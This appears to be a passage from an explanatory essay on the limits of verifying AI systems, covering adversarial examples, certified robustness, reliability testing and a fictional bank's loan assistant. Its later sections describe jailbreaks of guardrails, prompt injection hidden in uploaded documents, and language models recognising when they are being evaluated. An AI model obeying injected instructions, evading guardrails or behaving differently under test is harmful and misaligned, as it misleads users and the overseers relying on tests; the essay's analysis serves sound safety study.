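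In the tests, the researchers searched for the small changes that would do the most damage. These changes completely distorted the images produced by AUTOMAP, an earlier neural network for MRI reconstruction. They searched harder for changes that would damage FIRENET's images, but the error in those images was never much larger than the change itself. When they gave AUTOMAP's distorted image to a FIRENET as an additional input, the FIRENET repaired it. The researchers acknowledge that other tests might expose other weaknesses, which is why the proof is important.

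They also trained another network, a U-net, on images of ellipses with noise added to the measurements. It resisted the worst changes they could find, but it almost completely erased a small added detail of a kind that wasn't in the training images. In a medical scan, that detail could be a tumour. A similar problem occurred in the 2019 fastMRI competition, run by Facebook and New York University, where networks with good image-quality scores missed small but medically relevant abnormalities. Testing only for stability would not reveal this problem. FIRENET's own guarantee is also weaker for images that are far from sparse.

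Other researchers in medical imaging are fairly optimistic. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) is about tomography, which reconstructs cross-sections of an object from measurements taken from outside it. The paper accepts that algorithms can compute suitable networks only under some conditions, and that training an accurate and stable network is difficult. But it cites FIRENET as a good example of success under the sparsity condition, and points to other active work on stable reconstruction. This optimism is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which covers only problems without such extra conditions.

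### Dynamical systems that no amount of data makes learnable

In 2026, the University of Cambridge announced that even the most powerful AI cannot solve some problems, no matter how much data it receives. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024) is the paper behind the announcement, and it appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026. The paper's main theorems concern a specific task in the study of systems that change over time, such as fluids or sea ice.

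In such a system, an unknown rule F turns each state into the next, so that xₙ₊₁ = F(xₙ). The algorithm receives pairs of consecutive states and must learn the system's spectrum, a set of numbers λ that describe how quantities grow, decay or oscillate. A quantity that halves at every step has λ = 1/2, and one that switches sign at every step without changing in size has λ = −1. Mathematicians define the spectrum through the Koopman operator, which turns any measurement of the current state into the same measurement one step later.

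Colbrook and colleagues prove that for certain classes of systems, no algorithm converges to the correct spectrum for every system in the class, even with unlimited data. One such class consists of simple systems that are smooth and reversible and whose state is a single number between 0 and 1. No randomised algorithm can guarantee convergence with a probability above 50 per cent for every system in the class. This limit concerns the worst case, so an algorithm may work well on most of the systems and fail on one that someone designed to defeat it.

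The proof constructs systems that are consistent with the data so far but whose later behaviour changes the correct answer. A simpler example shows why an algorithm may be unable to determine when it has enough data. If a sensor reads 0 for the first million steps and 1 from then on, the average after a million steps is 0, although the long-run average is 1. The running average does approach 1 with enough further data, but the theorem is stronger, because for some systems the estimates of the spectrum never settle on the correct answer.

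Extra knowledge about the system can make learning possible. A system is measure-preserving if it keeps volumes in the space of possible states the same, as an ideal pendulum without friction does. A smoothness bound is a known limit on how far apart two nearby states can move in one step. If the algorithm can rely on both, it converges as the data grow, and it also reports a bound on its error. With less knowledge, it needs several limits, one after another:

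| What the algorithm can assume | Successive limits needed |
|---|---|
| Measure-preserving, with a known smoothness bound | 1 |
| A known smoothness bound only | 2 |
| Measure-preserving and continuous | 2 |
| Continuous only | 3 |

For example, the algorithm may first have to increase the number of data points M without limit, and only then the number N of quantities it tracks. The order can change the result. M/(M + N) approaches 1 if M goes to infinity first, 0 if N does, and 1/2 if the two are always equal. Colbrook and colleagues prove that no general rule for increasing M and N together can replace the separate limits. Since nobody can collect an infinite amount of data before starting the next step, a method that needs several limits gives its users no way to know how much data is enough.

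Some questions remain hard even with both assumptions, such as whether the system has an exact λ other than 1 or only values that fit approximately. No algorithm that uses a single limit can settle this for every system, but the approximate values are often enough for forecasting.

The researchers applied their methods to monthly satellite data on Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. They predicted which areas would be open water, up to six months ahead, for the years 2012 to 2020. Their forecasts more than one month ahead were more accurate than those of IceNet, a deep learning model, and SEAS5, a leading conventional forecasting model. Training took less than a second on a laptop, whereas IceNet takes more than a day on a graphics processor. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't rule out useful forecasts of a particular system, even a complicated one.

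Colbrook and colleagues also suggest that their results may shed light on hallucinations, because a language model produces text one step at a time and a small change in the prompt can lead to a very different answer. The university's announcement repeats this suggestion. The connection is possible, but so far it is only an analogy, because the theorems concern the spectrum of a system rather than the truth of sentences, and the experiments are on oscillators, fluid flows and sea ice.

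## Inputs chosen to cause failure

In 2013, researchers showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image. Such changes, called adversarial perturbations, matter because an attacker can deliberately construct inputs that would rarely occur by chance. Defences often failed soon after publication, so some researchers looked for an explanation in the geometry of the inputs.

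### Why errors are close by on a sphere

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, so it corresponds to a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. If all the images lie on a sphere of radius 1 in this space, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. Their average is therefore 1/3,072, and a typical coordinate is only about 0.018 in size.

Now divide the sphere into a northern half, where the first coordinate is positive, and a southern half. A northern point more than 0.1 away from the southern half needs a first coordinate of about 0.1, more than five times the typical size. Hardly any points have one. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a standard bound on the share of the sphere that lies more than ε from one half:

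share ≤ √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about −15.4, and the share is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, or one point in 7 million. The same bound holds for a set of any shape that covers at least half the sphere, because a half sphere has the fewest points near it of any set that size. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

Even a good classifier, whose errors cover much less than half the sphere, leaves almost every input close to an error. If the errors cover 1 per cent of the sphere, at least half of all points are within 0.042 of one, and all but one point in 7 million are within 0.142, whereas two random points are about 1.4 apart.

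*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) derives an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error. The limit is roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 3,072 dimensions, the limit is 0.042 for an error rate of one in 100 and 0.086 for one in a million, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles it.

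They also trained networks to tell apart two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but a deliberate search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Random testing had given evidence of a very low failure rate, but it did not show that failures would be hard to find deliberately.

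But the theorem assumes that the classifier makes some errors. A program that measures a point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15 makes none, so an attacker has no errors to find. Gilmer and colleagues trained one network that reached a perfect solution of this kind, using a structure well suited to the problem and an unlimited supply of examples. The same kind of network trained on only a million examples passed 20 million random tests but still had errors.

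### How far the geometry applies to real images

Shafahi and colleagues prove a broader theorem, which applies even to a classifier that makes no errors. They count a perturbation as adversarial if it moves an input out of its class, whether or not the correct answer has changed. Suppose the northern half of the sphere is one class and the southern half another. Nearly every point is then within 0.1 of the boundary, so a small perturbation can move it into the other class, and a perfect classifier correctly changes its answer. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes this definition from a stricter one, which requires the classifier to misclassify the altered input.

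The theorem also assumes that no class is too concentrated. For images whose values run from 0 to 1, the share of a class that is either misclassified or within ε of another label is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over all possible images. Take ε = 0.5, which is enough to move one colour value by half its range. The bound becomes 1 − 0.066U, and it guarantees nothing once U exceeds 15. A class that occupies less than one-fifteenth of all possible images must have a U above 15, and photographs of cats occupy far less than that, since nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static. For real photographs and small changes, the formula is therefore empty.

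Shafahi and colleagues recognise that real images are concentrated, and they show that high dimension alone does not make a problem hard. Enlarging pictures of handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block quadruples the dimension. The smallest change that can defeat every classifier doubles, but so does the size of the image, so the problem is exactly as hard as before. They attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the images instead. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. They also note that a classifier allowed to answer "I don't know" can avoid the result, although an attacker could then push many images into that category.

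Gilmer and colleagues checked how well their limit fits MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. They could construct a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 per cent of the images at an average distance of 6.59. Robustness on these images could therefore improve a good deal before geometry required a lower error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reasonably treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not a proof about real images.

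Human vision also implies that an accurate and robust classifier is possible, according to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), because people recognise images accurately even when the images are slightly perturbed. The paper adds that learning such a classifier from data may take many more examples than learning one that is merely accurate.

### Accuracy against robustness

Adversarial training makes a network more robust but often less accurate on ordinary images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, and they construct a problem where it is.

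Suppose the bank has one strong clue about each applicant, which correctly indicates repayment or default 95 per cent of the time, and 10,000 weak clues. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 for people who will repay and −0.03 for people who won't. One weak clue is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift every weak clue by 0.06, a tiny amount compared with its ordinary variation, can make a defaulter's weak clues look exactly like a repayer's.

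Now consider any classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time without an attacker:

1. The strong clue is wrong for 5 per cent of applicants. To keep its total errors to 1 per cent, the classifier can be wrong about at most a fifth of these people. It must usually believe the weak clues over the strong one.
2. For the other 95 per cent, the attacker reverses the weak clues. These applicants now look just like the people in step 1, with the two kinds of clue in conflict.
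3. The classifier again believes the weak clues, and it is now wrong at least four times out of five. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most about 0.2 × 95 = 19 per cent.

In this problem, a classifier with an error rate of δ when there is no attack has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A classifier that is 96 per cent accurate without an attack is therefore at most 76 per cent accurate under one. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95 per cent accurate in both cases. More data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy with and without an attack is part of the problem itself.

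Photographs may not present the same conflict between accuracy and robustness. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard collections. For CIFAR-10, which has small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, researchers usually let an attacker change each colour value by up to 0.031 of its range. Any two training images from different classes differed by 0.212 or more in at least one value. The other collections had similar gaps, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

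If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the class containing the closest point is accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. If an attacker changes an image of a cat by less than r, the image is still less than r from the class of cats and more than r from every other class, so the answer stays the same. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. This argument doesn't apply to the problem that Tsipras and colleagues construct, because its classes overlap.

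The classifier in the proof requires the position of every possible cat image, but developers have only a few thousand photographs. A new cat image may be closer to one of their dog photographs than to any of their cat photographs. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't prove perfect accuracy on all future images. They found that networks trained with robust methods did much better on training images than on new ones, and that dropout, a common remedy, narrowed the gap for two of the methods. The trade-off on these images therefore looks like a weakness of training, as in the case of stable networks that exist but that developers can't find.

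Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74 per cent accuracy against a standard set of attacks, with the usual limit on how much each image could be altered. This was 3 percentage points above the previous best, while the best accuracy on unaltered images was close to 100 per cent. They predicted that with larger models and more data, accuracy under attack would level off at about 90 per cent. In a small test, people also levelled off near 90 per cent, because some of the altered images no longer matched their original labels. Perfect accuracy may therefore be the wrong target for this benchmark, but 74 per cent is still well below what people manage.

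### Robust networks have to be large

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives one reason why robustness requires larger networks. A network with about n parameters can fit n training examples. Fitting them smoothly, so that small changes in the input have small effects, takes about n × d parameters, where d is the dimension of the inputs.

The proof uses concentration of measure again. Suppose the labels are coin flips. A function that changes slowly cannot give one answer on a large part of the sphere and the opposite answer on another large part, because nearly every point is close to both. If L is the function's Lipschitz constant, the limit on how steeply it can change, the probability that it matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). With N functions to choose from, the probability that any of them matches is at most N times as high.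 Success therefore requires ln N to be at least about nd/L². A network with p parameters offers roughly eᵖ different functions, up to logarithmic factors, so

p ≥ nd/L², or equivalently L ≥ √(nd/p).

MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 values each. By this formula, a network with 60,000 parameters can fit random labels only if L is at least 28, and reaching L = 1 requires 47 million parameters.

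The theorem requires labels that are at least partly random, and it applies only to networks that fit the data more closely than this noise justifies. It therefore doesn't apply if developers stop training before that point. The inputs must also be concentrated like points on a sphere, or consist of several groups that are each concentrated this way. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop this concentration condition and get a weaker bound for any bounded data, L ≥ √(n/p), without the factor d.

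For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the robust networks of the time had at most a billion. They call their discussion of real data highly speculative, mainly because nobody knows the effective dimension of photographs, which is much lower than the number of pixels. The estimate is also only a minimum, and training may find a jagged solution even when the network is large enough for a smooth one.

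### Randomised smoothing

Although no training method makes a network robust everywhere, there is a way to certify its answer on a particular image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to the image many times, run the network on each noisy copy, and return the most common label. With two classes, if the leading label has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, no perturbation with a total size below

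R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. The total size here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

This works because a small change to the image leaves the distribution of noisy copies almost the same, so the network must give most of the copies the same labels as before. In the worst case, a perturbation of size s reduces the leading label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above one half as long as s is below R.

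Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so users estimate it from samples. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels all 3,000 noisy copies "cat". By the same arithmetic as in the bank's test of 3,000 applications, p is above 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09, the certified radius is about 1.5. The certificate covers every perturbation within that radius, including any that an attacker chooses, but there is a 5 per cent risk that the sample was misleading.

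Smoothing works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs, whereas exact verifiers have to analyse their neurons. However, it takes thousands of runs for each image and loses some accuracy because the network has to recognise noisy pictures. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49 per cent of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, with 67 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. At a radius of 3, the figures were 12 and 44 per cent. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel completely or 1,000 pixels by about 3 per cent each. The guarantee does not cover rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object.

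### Whether some prompt defeats every guardrail

Developers of language models add guardrails, which are rules and filters meant to block harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt, or text sent to the model by a user, that gets past the guardrails. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, claims to prove that every finite set of guardrails has at least one jailbreak. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* has published the proof, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

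The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let x be a prompt that the policy forbids, and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is more than n bits long". Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. A short program could then search all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such an x, and output it. The program needs only fixed instructions and the number n. If n is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits, so the whole program may be a few thousand bits long. It would output a prompt that, according to the verified proof, no program under a million bits can output, which is a contradiction. For large enough n, the checker can therefore never verify such a statement, although it is true of infinitely many prompts.

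This is correct, but it concerns how briefly a program can describe a prompt, not whether the guardrails block it. Vassilev even draws x from the set of prompts that are unacceptable under the policy and blocked, so the theorem's unprovable truths are about prompts that don't get through. His conclusion that some prompts evade every policy doesn't follow. A guardrail that rejects everything is a counterexample, and so is one that accepts only 100 approved questions, if their answers are harmless.

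His second theorem, for prompts of limited length, has another gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about x is false, and he counts the checker's failure to verify it as a limitation, even though a checker should not verify false statements.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a sounder argument by applying Rice's theorem to guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. It also shows that no finite list of forbidden programs is enough, because infinitely many programs are dangerous. Neither result rules out a short list of permitted programs.

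People have found ways past many guardrails, and Vassilev gives good reasons for this that don't depend on Gödel. Language is ambiguous, and the same request can be innocent in one setting and harmful in another, so a filter that must let useful questions through will misjudge some requests. He also stresses that his proof doesn't show how to find a jailbreak. He recommends constant testing, frequent updates and preparations to limit the damage, and according to Help Net Security he hopes to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. That goal is sensible, but a proof that a jailbreak exists doesn't show how much it would cost to find. If finding one takes a billion attempts and the developer closes an account after ten, attackers may never find it.

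Help Net Security also cites tests in which attackers bypassed models' guardrails by retraining them, succeeding in 72 per cent of cases with Claude Haiku and 57 per cent with GPT-4o. These figures don't measure how often a cleverly worded prompt would succeed.

### Bringing out rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from probabilities. They treat a language model as a mixture of two components, a well-behaved one and a badly behaved one with a small weight α. Before any prompt, the model follows the bad component with probability α. Each sentence of a prompt is evidence about which component is at work, and by Bayes' rule it changes the odds. If sentences typical of the bad component raise the logarithm of the odds by at least β on average, a prompt of

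(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is enough to make the model behave almost as badly as the bad component does, with ε as the remaining difference on a scale of behaviour from −1 to 1.

For example, if α is one in 100 million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives (18.4 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or between four and five sentences. If training makes the bad component a million times rarer, the prompt needs fewer than three extra sentences. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds about 1.4 sentences to the required prompt. A developer's instruction at the start of the conversation helps more, because the required prompt grows in proportion to the instruction's length.

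Wolf and colleagues summarise this as showing that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with a nonzero probability. But the theorem also requires the bad component to stay bad after every possible prompt, and to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. For example, a model might write an offensive sentence with a probability of one in a million, whatever came before. No prompt makes this behaviour more likely, although its probability is nonzero. The model can't be written as the required mixture, because a component that is always offensive would produce k offensive sentences in a row with probability 1, while the model does so with probability 10⁻⁶ᵏ. The component's weight α could be at most 10⁻⁶ᵏ for every k, so it would have to be zero.

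The assumption is more plausible for real models than for the imaginary one, because real models do adapt to the text they are given. Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2, a model from 2023, with prompts constructed according to their theory. About three sentences were enough to reverse its trained behaviour on a personality trait, close to what they had predicted. Their result is more informative than Vassilev's in this respect, because it limits the length of the prompt and comes with evidence that such prompts can be easy to produce. But they had full access to the model, and the trait was agreeableness, not willingness to help build a weapon. Their experiment gives no estimate of how much effort an attacker would need against a current commercial model.

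The theorem also applies only to the model, not to the whole system. If the bank's filter replaces every offer of a loan above the limit with a refusal, no prompt of any length can make the system offer such a loan.

### Instructions hidden in data

The attacker does not have to be the user. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the system will read, such as a web page or an email. A loan applicant might upload an employer's letter containing an instruction to the bank's assistant. The assistant receives its real instructions and the letter as one stream of text, and nothing in the model reliably separates them. Help Net Security notes that the security organisation OWASP ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language models in 2025, and that it became a recurring cause of real incidents that year.

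Official bodies and developers don't expect a complete solution to prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared it to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because databases offer a strict way to mark text as data. Language models have no equivalent, and the centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the same way. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI likened prompt injection to scams aimed at people and judged it unlikely ever to be fully solved.

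Defences reduce the success rate. Anthropic (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, tested a version of its model Claude that operates a web browser. Attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. Three months later, in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, the company reported a different test, in which attacks on a newer model with better safeguards succeeded about 1 per cent of the time. It said that even this rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

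Averages of this kind depend on which attacks the testers tried, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Repeating the same attack may do no better than trying it once, but a new kind of attack could have a much higher chance of success than 1 per cent.

The bank can get a firmer guarantee by restricting what the assistant can do. If the assistant that reads applicants' letters has no access to accounts and can only write a summary for a loan officer, no sentence in a letter can make it transfer money. A letter could still distort the summary, so the officer should take the applicant's income from payroll records rather than from the summary.

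## Showing a low failure rate by testing

When the bank tested its loan program on 3,000 applications and found no failures, it could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails on fewer than one application in 1,000. Some systems have to be far more reliable than that. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the requirement most often quoted for civil airliners as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, would fly about 100 million hours in total. Even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in that fleet.

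### How many failure-free hours

Suppose a system handles K inputs an hour and has the same small probability p of failing on each. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is (1 − p) multiplied by itself Kt times. This is very close to exp(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour. To support a limit of λ with 95 per cent confidence, testers have to run the system for so long that one failing at the rate λ would get through only 5 per cent of the time:

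exp(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For 99 per cent confidence, the failure-free test time needed is t = ln 100/λ ≈ 4.6/λ. The same multipliers apply to systems that act only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown system, counting demands instead of hours (Ladkin, 2015, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*).

| Limit on failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% | Failure-free hours for 99% | One system running non-stop, for 95% |
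|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 years |

A system that passes a test at 95 per cent confidence can have a much smaller chance than that of being good enough. Suppose one in 100 candidate systems meets the limit comfortably and the other 99 just miss it. About five of the 99 will pass by luck, so only about one in six of the systems that pass will be good enough.

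### More copies and fewer bugs

Testers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once. In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much this helps. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours, and worked out how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure:

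| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A failure-free test that supported the requirement with 95 per cent confidence would take three times as long.

Developers normally fix a bug when a test reveals it, so a program should become more reliable during testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as developers removed the first six bugs. If the program reads ten inputs a second, the required probability is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even if the trend continued perfectly, developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and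 testers would wait an average of 340,000 years for the last one to cause a failure. For the other five programs, the average wait would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns from testing in data from a military-style command and control system. After 6,380 seconds of running and 40 failures, the system's estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds and 130 failures, it was 1,054 seconds. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it makes less difference. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the bugs would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

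A fix can also introduce a new bug. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers this the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix could do. He argues that the cautious approach is to treat the program as new after every fix and count only the failure-free operation since then.

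### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also ask how long a system that has not yet failed is likely to keep working. They use Bayesian statistics, in which the tester starts with a prior distribution (probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test) and updates it with the results. To represent ignorance, they treat every failure rate as equally plausible at the start. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of the rate λ is then t₀ · exp(−λt₀). Averaging exp(−λt), the chance of surviving another t hours, over this density gives

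probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀/(t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a million more is one in 1,001.

Complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, as Littlewood and Strigini admit, and a tester may have good reasons to trust a system before testing it. But most of the final confidence then has to come from those reasons rather than from the test. In one of their examples, the tester wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. The tester must already put that chance at about 46 per cent before the test, which then raises it by only about four percentage points.

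None of this limits how reliable a system can be, only how well anyone can justify a claim about its reliability in advance. Littlewood points out that the safety records of then-recent airliners bore out the claims engineers had made for them before they entered service.

### Slow systems and modest targets

Testing takes much less time for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected testing time before the first failure if each test takes a tenth of a second and the required failure probability is still 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. It is 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, 1.3 years for one that handles an input a day, and 16 days for one that handles an input a month. They warn that these figures are optimistic, because systems that act less often usually need more time for each input and someone has to check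 whether each answer is right.

A low failure rate is also easier to show when the target is modest. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a protection system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when sensors detect danger. Its software was allowed to fail on up to one demand in 1,000 because a simpler system without software served as a backup. Supporting this rate with 99 per cent confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure. The operator had a simulator that could produce realistic demands, and the plan was to run 5,000.

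Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that testers can sometimes try every input. His example is software that reads three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which have 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible combinations. His test set-up ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, so a 32-core computer could test them all in under four hours. For larger programs, 4.6 million random tests without a failure would show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the software fails no more than once in a million runs. The same computer could run those tests in under ten minutes. For software that runs continuously, the equivalent is 4.6 million hours of testing, which he concedes is barely plausible.

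Many AI systems are closer to Ashmore's example than to flight control. The bank can run thousands of copies of its assistant in parallel, and each question takes seconds, so computing time is not the main obstacle to testing it. But the calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones customers will ask, that the assistant stays the same, that someone can recognise every failure, and that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. Each of these assumptions is harder to ensure for AI than for a reactor's shutdown system.

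### Changing conditions and new versions

Suppose the loan program wrongly refuses 10 per cent of self-employed applicants and treats everyone else correctly. If one applicant in 10,000 is self-employed, the program's failure rate is one in 100,000. If the bank then advertises to freelancers and the self-employed share rises to 5 per cent, the failure rate becomes one in 200, even though the program hasn't changed and the original test was sound.

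Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that past and future inputs must have an identical distribution, not merely a similar one. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it doesn't perform its normal function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and records from ordinary use may contain millions of hours without that combination. If it occurs now and then in a new application, the software will fail there regularly, even though the inputs match the old ones in every other respect. Engineers may not know which conditions matter. In another of their examples, developers were certain that their software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals, but when assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

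Retraining causes a different problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that test results count only for the version of the software that produced them. If the bank processes 20,000 applications a month and retrains its program every month, each version is tested on at most 20,000 applications. Even if a version handles all of them without a failure, the bank can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about one in 6,700.

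Testing new versions until one passes does not show that the failure rate is low. A program that fails once in 1,000 demands has about a 1 per cent chance of passing the reactor test of 4,603 demands. If a developer tries 100 versions with this failure rate, at least one will probably pass. Littlewood and Wright therefore propose that earlier failures should lengthen later tests. In their calculation, which starts from a test of 4,602 demands, if the first version fails on demand 1,000, the next test must be 5,635 demands long. If it fails only on the last demand, 2,033 further demands are enough, because the long run without failure is evidence of reliability. They assume that the fix did not introduce a new fault, which is a reasonable simplification for a small correction but much less reasonable for a retrained neural network.

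After a system changes, assessors can sometimes carry over part of its old record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites methods for doing this when there is evidence that the change improved the system. That evidence is hard to get for a neural network, because retraining can improve average performance and still make some rare case worse.

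### Recognising a failure

A failure that nobody notices is recorded as a success. If the bank's reviewers catch only half of the assistant's false answers, 3,000 answers without a recorded error support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 500, not one in 1,000. To calculate that limit, the bank would have to know what share of false answers its reviewers miss.

Checking the answers also takes a lot of time. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each answer, checking 3,000 takes 250 hours. To support a limit of one false answer in a million, the bank would have to check 3 million answers, which would take 250,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of full-time work. The bank could use another AI system as the reviewer, but it would then need evidence about how often that system makes mistakes.

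Whether a system acted correctly sometimes depends on what would have happened if it had acted differently. Salako and Muhammad discuss a monitor in a driverless car that can overrule the main software and brake. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, either it prevented one or it stopped needlessly. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the braking, but their answer then depends on the simulation. The monitor can also fail by missing a danger, which is usually more serious than a needless stop. Salako and Muhammad show that failure counts that don't distinguish between these mistakes can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to interpret them cautiously.

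### Models that recognise tests

A test record is also misleading if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers had programmed the cars to do this, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one example of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. People scored 0.92. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that about 13 per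 cent of transcripts from an automated audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have since come to distinguish tests from real use more often.

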